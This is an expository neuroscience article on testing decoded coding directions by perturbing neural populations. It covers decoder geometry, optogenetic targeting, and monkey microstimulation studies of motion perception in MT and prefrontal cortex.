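# Causal perturbation of neural populations along decoded coding directions

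## What a decoder axis is and what pushing along it tests

Neuroscientists can often work out what an animal is looking at, or what it is about to do, by recording from many neurons at once. They use a decoder, a statistical model that learns from past trials to predict a stimulus, a choice or a movement from neural activity. A good decoder shows that the information is present in the recorded tissue, but recordings alone rarely settle whether the rest of the brain uses it. To test this, experimenters excite or silence neurons to shift the population's activity in the direction the decoder identified, and check whether the animal's behavior shifts too. In an early experiment of this kind, in 1990, researchers passed weak current through clusters of motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys. Language model researchers now run much the same test on artificial networks, where they call it activation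 steering.

The animal's behavior sometimes changes with the decoder's output, but the output can also change a lot without affecting behavior. Simple geometry explains how this can happen.

### Three directions

The population activity vector, x, lists the firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment. It is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Repeated trials of the same kind give a cloud of points, because firing rates fluctuate even when nothing in the outside world changes. Three directions in this space are easy to confuse.

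The encoding direction, d, is the mean activity vector in condition B minus the mean in condition A, so it points from the center of the A cloud to the center of the B cloud. A neuron that fires equally on average in both conditions has a zero in d.

The decoder axis, w, is the set of weights for which the sum w·x (each neuron's rate times its weight, added up) best separates the two conditions. "Best" means the largest ratio of signal to noise, (w·d)² / (wᵀΣw). Here Σ is the noise covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each neuron's own trial-to-trial variance, and its other entries measure how far pairs of neurons fluctuate together. The weights that maximize the ratio are

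w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* (2014), for instance, used it to find the best weights for neurons in the rat's whisker area. w and d point the same way if the noise is independent and equally large in every neuron, but usually point in different directions otherwise.

The readout direction, r, is the weighting of the population's activity that the rest of the brain uses to produce behavior, and no recording shows it.

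Now let an experimenter change the activity by a vector p. To first order, meaning for pushes small enough that responses stay roughly proportional to them,

change in the decoder's output = w·p

change in behavior = r·p

where "behavior" stands for something graded, such as the animal's tendency to choose B. The quantity w·p is easy to measure. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), the experimenters trained a decoder of visual orientation on ordinary trials, stimulated neurons with no image present, and took the dot product of the evoked activity with each orientation's weights. For r·p one has to watch the animal.

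Under these formulas, a push along w changes behavior whenever r has any component along w, so a behavioral effect shows that the two directions overlap but not that they coincide.

Training the decoder on the animal's choices instead of on the stimulus gives a choice axis, which is often a poor estimate of r. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023) examined area MT, a motion-sensitive part of monkey visual cortex. A neuron's sensitivity to motion correlated at 0.651 with its weight on the axis for motion direction, but at only 0.039 with its weight on the choice axis. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* (2020) describes how such a mismatch could arise. Downstream circuits may weight the neurons badly, so that noise irrelevant to the stimulus affects the choice. Alternatively, the decision may form elsewhere and feed back to MT, in which case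 the choice axis reflects that feedback and a push along it need not have any effect.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose that neuron 1 responds to the stimulus and neuron 2 does not, and that both receive the same noise. Neuron 1 fires 2 units more in condition B than in condition A, so d = (2, 0). The shared noise has variance 1, and each neuron adds a little private noise of variance 0.1:

Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

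The determinant is 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and the inverse is [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] divided by 0.21. Multiplying by d and dropping the common factor gives

w ∝ (1.1, −1)

Neuron 2 carries no information about the stimulus on its own, but it gets nearly as much weight as neuron 1 because it provides a nearly clean copy of the noise in neuron 1. Subtracting it removes most of that noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the two conditions are equally common, the best classifier that uses neuron 1 alone gets about 83% of trials right. Subtracting neuron 2 raises this to about 99%.

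Suppose behavior depends only on neuron 1, so r = (1, 0), and neuron 2 has no connection to neuron 1. Suppressing neuron 2 by 2 units gives p = (0, −2).

w·p = (1.1)(0) + (−1)(−2) = 2

r·p = (1)(0) + (0)(−2) = 0

The decoder's average outputs for the two conditions are only 2.2 apart, so this push moves condition A's average nearly all the way to condition B's. The decoder now misclassifies about 97% of condition-A trials, but the animal's choices do not change.

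Stimulation can also change behavior without changing the decoder's output. Raising neuron 1 by 1 unit and neuron 2 by 1.1 units changes the decoder's output by 1.1 − 1.1 = 0 but changes behavior by 1. Someone who watched only the decoder would conclude that the stimulation had failed.

Choice correlation, which measures how a neuron's fluctuations vary with the animal's choices while the stimulus stays fixed, doesn't help either. The two neurons' noise has a correlation of 1/1.1, or 0.91, so neuron 2's activity tends to be high when the animal chooses B. Neuron 2 therefore has a strong positive choice correlation, even though its decoder weight is negative and it has no causal effect on behavior.

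In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same arrangement to warn against reading decoder weights as maps of the brain. In their version, one channel measures a signal plus a distractor, such as a heartbeat, and another measures only the distractor. In a second, numerical case, they chose the noise so that the uninformative channel received a positive weight twice as large as the informative one. The uninformative channel alone correlated with the condition at 0.04, while the optimal combination of both channels correlated at 0.92.

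To correct for this, Haufe and colleagues multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, which shows where the signal is present. Here Σw = (0.21, 0), which is the encoding direction d up to scale. This conversion doesn't help find r. For r, the useful model is instead one that predicts behavior from neural activity, because the experimenter now sets that activity, as Haufe and colleagues note about optogenetics.

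### How a decodable dimension can be inert

Noise cancellation is only one way for a dimension to be inert, meaning that a push along it leaves behavior alone. There are at least five ways in all:

- The weights cancel noise. The push lands on neurons that help the decoder by subtraction and that the animal's brain does not use in this way.
- Nothing downstream takes the signal as input. The information is there, and r is zero along that dimension.
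- Another area carries the same signal, and the animal can rely on either. A readout of this sort works like a logical OR and not like a weighted sum, so the first-order formula breaks down: silencing either area alone does little, and silencing both does a lot.
- The circuit recovers. Connections within the population pull the activity back before the decision falls due. The p that counts is whatever remains of the push at that later moment.
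- The signal follows the decision instead of causing it. Activity that reports a finished choice can be an excellent predictor of it, sometimes the best in the recording.

A lack of behavioral change looks much the same in all five cases, so telling them apart takes further experiments. Silencing two areas together can expose redundancy, and pushing later in the trial leaves the circuit less time to recover. The first step in testing whether a signal follows the decision is to check when it appears.

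### What the tools can target

The formulas take p as given, but an experimenter can apply only the pushes that the equipment can produce, and the equipment is fairly crude.

Microstimulation passes a weak current through an electrode. The current excites neurons near the tip and also nearby axons, whose cell bodies may be elsewhere. The experimenter cannot increase one neuron's activity while decreasing its neighbor's, so an electrode can move a population along a coding direction only where neurons with similar tuning are close together, as they are in MT.

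In optogenetics, experimenters give neurons the gene for an opsin, a protein that lets ions through the cell membrane when light hits it. With ordinary visible light, they can target a cell type and a patch of tissue but not individual cells. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* (Hira and Isomura, 2026) explains how two-photon excitation overcomes this limit. The laser emits infrared pulses, and an opsin molecule responds only if it absorbs two photons at nearly the same time. The probability of this grows with the square of the light's intensity, which confines the effect to a small volume around the focus. In two-photon holographic optogenetics, a liquid-crystal device splits the beam into many spots, one for each chosen neuron. Since the microscope also images the neurons' activity, experimenters can first measure what each cell responds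 to and then use tuning or decoder weight to select a small group of neurons, called an ensemble.

The term "single-cell resolution" overstates the precision of most of this work. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, got significant responses from 70% of the cells they targeted one by one in transgenic mice. A spot of light could drive a neuron within a zone 23 to 38 micrometers across and 35 to 77 micrometers in depth, depending on conditions, whereas a cell body is about 10 micrometers wide. Targeting was more precise in *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* (2025), where moving the light 20 micrometers off in depth abolished the response. Stray activation matters for the experiments discussed here because it can distort their results. Adesnik and Abdeladim (2021), in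 *Probing neural codes with two-photon holographic optogenetics*, point out that unintended cells, often directly above or below the target, can produce a behavioral effect that the targeted ensemble did not cause, or cancel one that it did.

The vector p depends on how much each cell fires as well as on which cells are chosen. Bounds, Sadahiro and colleagues (2023) report in *All-optical recreation of naturalistic neural activity with a multifunctional transgenic reporter mouse* that earlier experiments had not controlled how much each cell fired. Neurons differ in how much opsin they make and in how easily they fire, so the same amount of light produces more spikes in some neurons than in others. Bounds and colleagues therefore calibrated how each neuron's spiking depended on light and how its recorded fluorescence depended on spiking. They could then recreate the firing rates that a visual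 stimulus had evoked across a population.

Matching the signs of the decoder's weights is harder. A decoder axis normally has both positive and negative weights, so pushing along it means exciting some neurons while suppressing others. Opsins that suppress firing exist, but nobody knows in advance when a neuron will spike, so the laser has to stay on the cell continuously. Adesnik and Abdeladim note that laser power and brain heating then limit how many cells it can suppress. Most holographic experiments only excite neurons, whereas the push that moved the decoder in the two-neuron example was a suppression.

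The targeted neurons also affect other neurons. Hira and Isomura describe a mapping study in mouse visual cortex in which exciting single cells had a mostly inhibitory net effect on the others, and they say many later experiments found the same. The real p therefore includes many small changes that the experimenter didn't intend.

Inactivation temporarily silences a whole area with a drug or with light, which often works by exciting the area's own inhibitory neurons. Geometrically, inactivation moves the activity from its current state toward zero, along an axis the experimenter doesn't choose. It tests whether a behavior needs the area, but it cannot isolate one dimension within the area or resolve the redundancy problem.

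### Pushes that respect natural activity and pushes that violate it

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, offer a way to judge what a perturbation result is worth. Neurons are connected and share inputs, so their natural activity covers only a small part of the space of possible patterns. Jazayeri and Afraz call the part that a population visits during a task its intrinsic manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another point that the task itself produces, while an off-manifold perturbation creates a pattern that never occurs naturally. They compare this to studying a clock, where someone who wants to learn what a cogwheel does should turn the whole wheel rather than move its atoms one by one.

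Four combinations matter most:

| Push | Behavior changes selectively | Behavior does not change |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | The population contains a neural code; look for a smaller set of neurons that still controls behavior | Informative: either the correlation with behavior is a by-product, or control needs other or more neurons |
| Off-manifold | The population contains a neural code, and the natural correlations that the push broke did not matter | Among the least informative results: the area may be irrelevant, the set of neurons too small, or the push badly aimed |

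The two-neuron example belongs in the upper right cell. Suppressing neuron 2 by 2 units moves the average condition-A trial to (0, −2), which is well inside the cloud of condition B: about 15% of natural B trials fall further from B's center. Any test on the recordings would classify the result as an ordinary B trial with low shared noise, but the animal still behaves as in condition A. Jazayeri and Afraz's reading of such a result is correct here, because the decoder's link to behavior through neuron 2 is a by-product.

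Off-manifold pushes can work when the unnaturalness of the activity does not matter downstream. Electrical stimulation of primary visual cortex makes people see a flash unlike anything they normally see, which suggests that the evoked activity is unnatural. Yet strong enough stimulation there makes an animal look toward the corresponding location in its visual field. In rats that judged the pitch of sounds, stimulating auditory cortex neurons indiscriminately only made performance worse. Stimulating only the axons from auditory cortex to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, biased choices in the direction expected from the neurons' frequency tuning.

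Jazayeri and Afraz give a cautionary example of a perturbation that seemed to have no effect. When experimenters silenced the premotor cortex of mice on one side, the activity that prepares a movement kept its selectivity, as if that side did not matter. Silencing both sides badly disrupted the selectivity, even after accounting for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two hemispheres are tightly coupled, and the intact one had been compensating for the silenced one.

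A smaller share of a random push lies along the relevant dimensions as the population grows. In a space of N neurons, on average only about √(k/N) of the push's length lies inside a given k-dimensional subspace. With 1,000 neurons and three relevant dimensions, that is about 5%.

An acknowledged weakness of the scheme is that "on-manifold" always refers to a chosen set of neurons. Even if those neurons are pushed into a natural pattern, the neurons outside the set, which would normally change with them, stay as they were, so every perturbation is off-manifold for the brain as a whole. A null result from a faithful push is therefore better evidence than one from a crude push, but not as good as the table suggests.

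Timing also matters, because a pattern that is natural late in a trial is unnatural early on. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) argues for stimulation that responds to ongoing activity, because the effects of a push may fade over repeated trials or even reverse when the animal's behavioral state changes.

### Stimulus information that informs the choice

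*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a strict definition of when a decodable signal is part of the code the animal uses. A feature of neural activity belongs to the neural code for a task only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that same information to make its choice.

Neural activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice without the animal benefiting from the stimulus information, if the two predictions rely on different features of the activity. For example, an animal might see green or blue and have to move left or right accordingly. Two neurons both fire their first spike earlier for green, so the sum of the two spike times separates the colors. If the downstream circuit has no access to the time when the color appeared, it can use only the difference between the spike times, and the choice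 depends on that difference. On a plot of the two spike times, the line that best separates the stimuli (the sensory boundary) is then perpendicular to the line that separates the choices (the decision boundary).

The sensory boundary is perpendicular to w, and the true decision boundary is perpendicular to r. In the two-neuron example, w and r are 42 degrees apart, so they overlap only partially.

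Panzeri and colleagues measure the overlap from recordings using what they call intersection information. In its simplest form, this is the probability that the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly on the same trial. Chance level is the product of the two separate probabilities. The measure has to use single trials because a decoder and an animal will both do worse as a stimulus gets fainter, so their average performance can match closely with no connection between them. Pica, Piasini and Safaai (2017) developed a formal measure of the same quantity in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, and *MINT* (2025), a software toolbox, computes it as the part of the neural information that concerns both stimulus and choice.

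Even a high value does not prove causation, because the recorded feature may only copy information that reaches the choice by another route, as neuron 2 copies neuron 1's noise, or it may reflect feedback about the decision from higher brain areas. The proposal therefore includes an intervention. The experimenter imposes chosen values on the feature, independently of everything else in the brain, and counts how often the animal's choice matches the stimulus that the decoder would infer from the imposed pattern. If the match falls to chance, the recorded link was only a correlation. Panzeri and colleagues would also weight each imposed pattern by how often it occurs naturally, because a bizarre pattern can strongly affect behavior yet play no part in normal perception. This weighting is close to a statistical version of Jazayeri and Afraz's concern.

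Pushing activity along a decoder axis also distinguishes instructive populations from permissive ones. An instructive population supplies the stimulus information on which the choice depends. A permissive population either must be active for the task or modulates performance, as with arousal, but supplies none of that information. Silencing either kind can impair performance, but imposed activity will shift choices in the direction it encodes only if the population is instructive.

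An experiment on touch in mice comes close to the full program. The mice reported the position of a pole that they felt with their whiskers, and both the rate and the timing of spikes in touch cortex predicted the pole's position and the animal's response. The experimenters then used light to trigger extra spikes in these neurons. This made the mice report a pole that was not there, but only while they were moving their whiskers, which suggests that whisking enables the effect. Adding information to the timing of the light pulses made no further difference, so spike timing in this task appears to be decodable but not to affect the animal's response.

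That last conclusion depends on how the neurons were stimulated. In a different whisker task, in which rats told textures apart, neighboring neurons fired at very different times. Panzeri and colleagues point out that light driving all the neurons at once would erase those differences, so an experiment using it would find no effect of timing even if the rats relied on timing completely. The pole-position experiment may have missed an effect of timing for the same reason.

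## Electrical stimulation of motion-sensitive and prefrontal neurons in monkeys

Neighboring neurons in MT have similar tuning, so even crude stimulation through a single electrode shifts population activity in a meaningful direction. Experimenters made use of this in 1990. Later studies used the same approach to investigate how the brain combines the artificial activity with visual input, and what happens when the stimulation is applied to prefrontal cortex, which is much closer to the decision.

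### The random-dot task

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task used in most of this work. A monkey stares at a central point while dots flicker in a circular window off to one side. Each dot lasts a moment before another replaces it. Some replacements appear a fixed distance away in one direction, which gives an impression of movement, and the rest appear at random places. The strength of the motion, which later papers call coherence, is the percentage of dots that move together. At 100% coherence all the dots drift the same way, and at 0% the display looks like television static.

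After one or two seconds the dots disappear and two lights come on, one for each possible direction. The monkey answers by looking at one of the lights and gets a drink if it is correct. The experimenters vary the coherence from trial to trial so that the monkey's accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect. They define its threshold as the coherence at which it answers correctly 82% of the time.

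Before stimulating any neurons, Newsome and colleagues checked that the monkeys needed MT for this task and that MT carried enough information to support it. Destroying 2 to 3 square millimeters of MT with a toxin raised the threshold three- to eightfold. The deficit appeared only in the half of the visual field served by the damaged side of the brain, and the monkey judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved but never fully recovered.

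To measure how much information the neurons carried about motion direction, the researchers recorded from 60 neurons while monkeys did the task. Their decoder compared each neuron with a hypothetical "antineuron" that preferred the opposite direction but was otherwise identical, and picked the preferred direction of whichever fired more. This is equivalent to a decoder axis with a weight of +1 on the neuron and −1 on the antineuron. For 76% of the neurons, the decoder's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. For one typical neuron, the decoder's threshold was 4.4% coherence, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%.

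So a single neuron could perform as well as the whole animal. But MT might still have been permissive, in Panzeri and colleagues' sense. Newsome and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which MT merely supplies a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that holds the signals for the judgment.

### Pushing one column

More than 90% of MT neurons respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to others. Neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns, and the preferred direction changes in an orderly way from one column to the next. Each part of the visual field has a complete set of these columns. Neurons in one column have largely overlapping receptive fields (the parts of the visual field in which a stimulus affects them).

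For a judgment between up and down, the encoding direction d has positive entries for neurons that prefer upward motion and negative entries for those that prefer downward motion. Current in an "up" column produces a push p with positive entries in that column and, ideally, zeros elsewhere, so the dot product d·p is positive. The push matches only the positive entries of d, because the electrode excites the "up" neurons without suppressing the "down" ones.

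Newsome and colleagues stimulated with 10-microampere pulses at 200 per second. Earlier measurements suggested that this current directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometers of the electrode tip. They stimulated only where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometers of the electrode's path. They placed the dots over the site's receptive field and moved them in either the site's preferred direction or the opposite one, called the null direction. On a randomly ordered half of the trials, they applied current for as long as the dots were visible. The monkey's reward depended only on the dots, so the monkey had nothing to gain from letting the current guide its choices.

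Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) tested 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of them: 18 of 38 in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of those 30 sites, the monkey chose the preferred direction more often. Salzman, Murasugi, Britten and Newsome (1992) extended the work to 139 experiments and found significant effects in 89. In 86 of those, stimulation shifted choices toward the preferred direction.

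The size of the effect has a convenient unit. Plotting the percentage of preferred-direction choices against coherence (positive for motion in the preferred direction, negative for the null direction) gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. Stimulation shifted this curve sideways. A standard way to estimate the shift is to fit

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−Q), where Q = β₀ + β₁C + β₂I

Here C is the signed coherence, and I is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the amount of real motion that would have changed the choices as much as the current did. In the two examples that Newsome and colleagues show, this ratio was 7.7% and 20.1% coherence.

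These are large effects. A monkey with no bias and a slope β₁ of 0.1 per percentage point, which is realistic for this task, chooses the preferred direction half the time when the dots have no net motion. A shift of 7.7% raises this to 68%, and a shift of 20.1% raises it to 88%.

The unit also has a simple meaning in terms of the readout direction r. Let s be the change in MT's activity that one extra percentage point of coherence causes. To first order, the shift equals

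(r·p) / (r·s)

This ratio compares the effects of the current and the dots on the choice. It doesn't determine p or r separately, so an effect of 20% could come from a small push closely aligned with r or a large push poorly aligned with it.

Three findings suggest that the current changed the perceived motion and not just the eye movement. The preferred directions and the corresponding positions of the two lights varied widely between sites, so no single motor bias would produce the pattern. Where the preferred direction reversed abruptly along the electrode's path, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometers apart biased the choices in opposite directions. When the dots fell outside the stimulated site's receptive field, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. The last two findings also suggest that the current stayed fairly local, though Newsome and colleagues acknowledge that they could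 map the columns only along the electrode's path and that some current almost certainly reached other columns.

*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments in visual cortex, reports that raising the current to 80 microamperes abolished the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. This fits the geometry, because a strong current excites columns with all preferred directions. Their positive and negative contributions to r·p cancel, but the extra activity still adds noise.

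### Tuned neurons that the judgment ignores

Stimulation had no significant effect at about half of the sites in the 1990 experiment, even though the neurons there were clearly tuned to direction. Badly placed electrodes could explain some of these failures, but part of the variation is systematic.

Most MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 MT sites while monkeys judged only the direction of motion. According to Cicmil and Krug, stimulation in two of the three monkeys biased these judgments most at sites without disparity tuning. It had little or no effect at sites tuned to both direction and disparity, even when the dots appeared at the depth those neurons preferred. A decoder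 would have read direction from either kind of site, but these two monkeys seem to have relied mainly on the sites without disparity tuning.

The readout can also depend on the task. Uka and DeAngelis stimulated disparity-tuned MT sites while monkeys performed two depth tasks. In the coarse task, the monkeys judged whether a noisy patch was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at, and stimulation biased their answers. In the fine task, they compared the depth of a patch with that of the ring around it. Stimulation had no effect on their answers, even though some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in this task too. Uka and DeAngelis suggest that MT neurons mostly encode depth relative to the point of fixation, whereas the fine task requires comparing adjacent surfaces. Many neurons in area V4 do encode such comparisons, and stimulating V4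 has biased judgments in a fine task.

With the same area and the same tool, r has a component along the disparity signal for the coarse judgment and apparently none for the fine one. The effect on the coarse task shows that the electrode could move the population in a way that the brain used. Without that effect, the null result in the fine task would be much weaker evidence.

Krug and colleagues found that the readout can depend on depth as well as direction of motion. Their monkeys watched a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots, whose front and back surfaces moved in opposite directions. Stimulating a site tuned to rightward motion at near depth biased the monkeys toward the rotation in which the front surface moves right. Stimulating a site tuned to rightward motion at far depth biased them toward the opposite rotation. Both sites were tuned to rightward motion, so a readout that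 only summed rightward activity could not have produced these opposite effects.

### Decision time and confidence

The current could add evidence that the monkey weighs along with the dots, or it could override the decision on some trials and do nothing on the rest. Either effect would make the monkey choose the preferred direction more often, so a bias in choices is not enough to tell them apart.

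Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen distinguished between these accounts in 2003 by letting two monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. A current of 5 microamperes biased the choices at 15 of 20 MT sites. At those sites, stimulation sped up choices of the preferred direction by nearly 40 milliseconds on average and slowed choices of the null direction by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other. The current therefore affected the decision even on trials where the monkey chose the null direction, which would not happen if it only occasionally overrode the decision.

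The slowing also suggests that the readout direction r has opposite signs for neurons that prefer upward and downward motion, as in Newsome's neuron–antineuron decoder. Suppose that the brain keeps two running totals of evidence, one for up and one for down, and that the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. If the "down" total depended only on "down" neurons, stimulating "up" neurons would leave it unchanged while making the "up" total rise faster. The "down" total would then reach threshold first only on trials when it happened to rise quickly, so the recorded "down" decisions would get faster. They got slower instead, which fits a model in which the evidence for each direction is the activity of the neurons that prefer it minus the activity of those that prefer the opposite direction.

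Ditterich and colleagues think the subtraction happens after MT, in the areas that receive its output. MT neurons with opposite preferences barely inhibit each other, and weak motion in a neuron's null direction usually makes it fire more.

Stimulation affects confidence in the same way. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, stimulated 63 sites in MT and the neighboring motion area MST. On some trials, the monkeys had a third option, a "sure bet" that gave a small but guaranteed reward. They tended to take it when the motion was weak or brief, and they were more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered, so taking the sure bet indicates low confidence.

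Overall, the monkeys took the sure bet no more often on stimulated trials, and if anything slightly less. Electrical current produces activity quite unlike that of normal vision, so it could reasonably have been expected to confuse them and make them opt for the sure bet more. Stimulation made them take the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when the dots moved in the null direction, so the curve relating sure bets to motion shifted sideways. Across sites, this shift correlated at 0.87 with the shift in the choice curve.

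To test whether the monkeys were simply unwilling to opt out more often, Fetsch and colleagues raised the current to 75 microamperes at eight sites. The monkeys became less accurate, and the share of sure bets rose from 45% to 49%, which shows that they would opt out more when the signal got worse. In another 42 experiments, the researchers left the electrode out and secretly added real motion to the display on half the trials. Choices and sure bets shifted much as they had with electrical stimulation.

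A model in which noisy evidence accumulates over time accounts for these results. Fetsch and colleagues fitted the effect of the current using only the sure bets, and the model then predicted how the current would change the choices of direction. They had to model the current as adding some motion and a little noise. The noise reflects a side effect of stimulation, which made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to the dots.

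In Jazayeri and Afraz's terms, the current must push the activity off-manifold, yet the monkeys responded almost as if they had seen slightly different dots. If downstream areas add up spikes from many MT neurons and keep only the balance between opposite directions, most of the unnatural detail in the activity does not affect the decision.

### Suppressing the same neurons with light

If adding spikes to an "up" column favors "up" choices, removing spikes from it should favor "down" choices. In 2018, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues tested this in two monkeys with the same dots and sure bet (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*). They used a virus to give MT neurons a protein that pumps chloride into the cell under red light, which makes the cell less likely to fire. They kept the light weak so that it affected only neurons within 300 to 500 micrometers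 of the tip of the optical fiber.

The light reduced the combined activity near the fiber by 33% on average, but the reduction varied a lot from trial to trial. On trials where it exceeded about 45%, the choice curve shifted by 2.1 percentage points of coherence away from the preferred direction, and the confidence curve shifted by 2.9. Firing also drops by chance on some trials without light, and those trials could be biased too because firing correlates with choice. Fetsch and colleagues therefore examined trials without light on which firing was equally low, and found significantly smaller shifts.

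The light biased choices in the predicted direction, but far more weakly than in the examples from 1990. Most sessions showed no reliable effect when analyzed whole, apparently because the bias faded. In the ten sessions long enough to test, the light shifted choices by 3.5 percentage points during the first 500 trials and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points afterwards. The light still suppressed the neurons after the bias faded, reducing firing by 28% in the early trials and by 40% in the later ones, and the neurons' direction tuning did not noticeably change.

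A similar change happened within single trials. Choices shifted by 4.7 points when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, and by 0.6 points when they lasted longer. The difference is only marginally significant for choices but clearer for confidence. This is odd because short and long trials came in random order and were identical until the short ones ended. The light suppressed the early activity equally in both. The monkey could not yet know how long the trial would last, so its brain could not have decided in advance to ignore the early activity only on long trials.

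Fetsch and colleagues doubt that rewards taught the monkeys to discount the suppressed neurons, since the monkeys earned about 4% more on trials with light than without it. They tentatively suggest that downstream circuits detect the abnormal silence in MT and rely instead on other sources, such as the rest of MT or other visual areas. This switch would take a few hundred milliseconds on each trial at first, but later in the session it would be in place from the start of the trial.

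The effects of electrical stimulation seem less prone to fading than those of suppression, but the evidence is mixed. In earlier stimulation experiments on one of the same monkeys, the biases in choice and confidence stayed stable throughout the session. In 1992, however, Salzman and colleagues saw their effects weaken over a session, which they attributed to tired or damaged neurons or a drifting electrode. The suppression data make those explanations less obvious, because they show that a bias can fade while the neurons near the device respond as before.

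The formula r·p treats r as fixed, but if Fetsch and colleagues are right, the perturbation itself can change r within tens of minutes. The lesion and stimulation results show that monkeys use MT to judge motion, and Katz and colleagues later impaired such judgments by silencing MT with a drug. Yet an experimenter who averaged over whole sessions with long displays could easily have concluded that monkeys do not use MT for this. In less familiar areas, nobody has that background knowledge, so a null result from suppression is harder to interpret.

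### Averaging in MT, either-or in prefrontal cortex

A task with only two possible answers shows how often stimulation changes a choice, but little about how stimulation combines with the visual stimulus. In 2002, Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction around a full circle by looking at the corresponding point. When the current and the dots favored different directions, the monkeys usually reported a direction in between (vector averaging), but when the two directions were nearly opposite, they tended to report one or the other (winner-take-all). *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* simulates the same kind of free report to test whether one recurrent circuit model can account for both two-way choices and continuous judgments.

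An averaging readout gets only a weak direction signal when the dots and the current favor nearly opposite directions. The two can be represented as arrows of equal length and added. If they point 100 degrees apart, the sum points 50 degrees from each and is 1.29 times as long as either arrow. At 150 degrees, the sum is only 0.52 times as long, and at 180 degrees the arrows cancel and the sum has no direction.

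In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) used free reports to compare MT with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a frontal area involved in decisions and the expectation of reward. Two monkeys estimated the direction of moving dots by looking at a point on a ring. More accurate answers earned more juice, but colored parts of the ring also raised or lowered the reward for choosing there, so the best answer depended on both motion and reward. Across 27 behavioral sessions and 41,106 choices, the monkeys' answers tracked the dots' direction but were biased toward the higher-reward parts of the ring.

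Ruff and colleagues could decode both motion and reward from both MT and dlPFC, but the two areas differed in how these signals were arranged in population space. They found the dimensions along which activity varied most with motion and the dimension along which it varied most with reward, then measured the angle between them. In 15 sessions with simultaneous recordings from a few dozen neurons, the angle was larger in MT than in dlPFC. The two signals mostly occupied separate dimensions in MT, so a decoder could estimate the direction of motion without information about the reward. In dlPFC the dimensions overlapped, so the same pattern of activity could correspond to different directions of motion under different reward conditions.

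Single neurons do not reveal whether a population encodes motion direction and expected reward in separate or overlapping dimensions. In a simulation, Ruff and colleagues gave neurons fixed direction tuning and let expected reward scale each neuron's response by a random amount. Different random draws from the same distribution produced separate dimensions in one population and overlapping dimensions in another. The overlap depends on how the scaling is coordinated across neurons.

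To predict the effects of stimulation, the researchers built a recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed back on one another, with two modules in sequence. They trained an MT-like module to report the direction of motion and the location of the reward independently. They then froze its connections and passed its output to a dlPFC-like module, which they trained to estimate the reward for every possible choice. The network's choice was the direction with the highest estimated reward.

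Activating a unit in the MT-like module shifted the network's choices toward that unit's preferred direction, as long as the dots moved within about 150 degrees of it. When a unit in the dlPFC-like module was activated, the network chose either the dots' direction or the unit's preferred direction, and almost never a direction in between. The effect of activation depended on the reward condition only in the dlPFC-like module.

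Ruff and colleagues then stimulated one electrode at a time in the monkeys, at 50 sites in MT and 33 in dlPFC. The results matched the network's on each point:

| | MT | dlPFC |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of motion and reward signals | Mostly separate dimensions | Overlapping dimensions |
| Choices under stimulation | Between the dots' direction and the site's preferred direction | One direction or the other |
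| Influence of reward on the effect | Little | Much larger effect when the higher reward lay in the site's preferred direction |

The average choice could not have shown this. If the dots move at 0 degrees and the site prefers 100 degrees, a monkey that always answers 50 has the same mean as one that answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The two differ only in the full distribution of their answers, which is why the ring mattered.

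Ruff and colleagues weakened the motion by lowering its coherence, to test whether the two areas differed only because the current was stronger relative to the dots in one of them. Stimulation then had more influence in both areas, but its effects still differed. In MT, choices moved closer to the site's preferred direction, while in dlPFC the monkeys reported the preferred direction on a larger share of trials.

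The areas also differed in that the MT receptive fields usually covered the dots, whereas the dlPFC response fields covered the ring where the monkeys looked to answer. In some sessions the experimenters moved the layout so that the MT receptive fields covered the ring instead. Stimulating MT then produced neither a systematic bias nor either-or choices. Exciting neurons that respond to the location of the answers is therefore not enough to cause the pattern seen with dlPFC stimulation.

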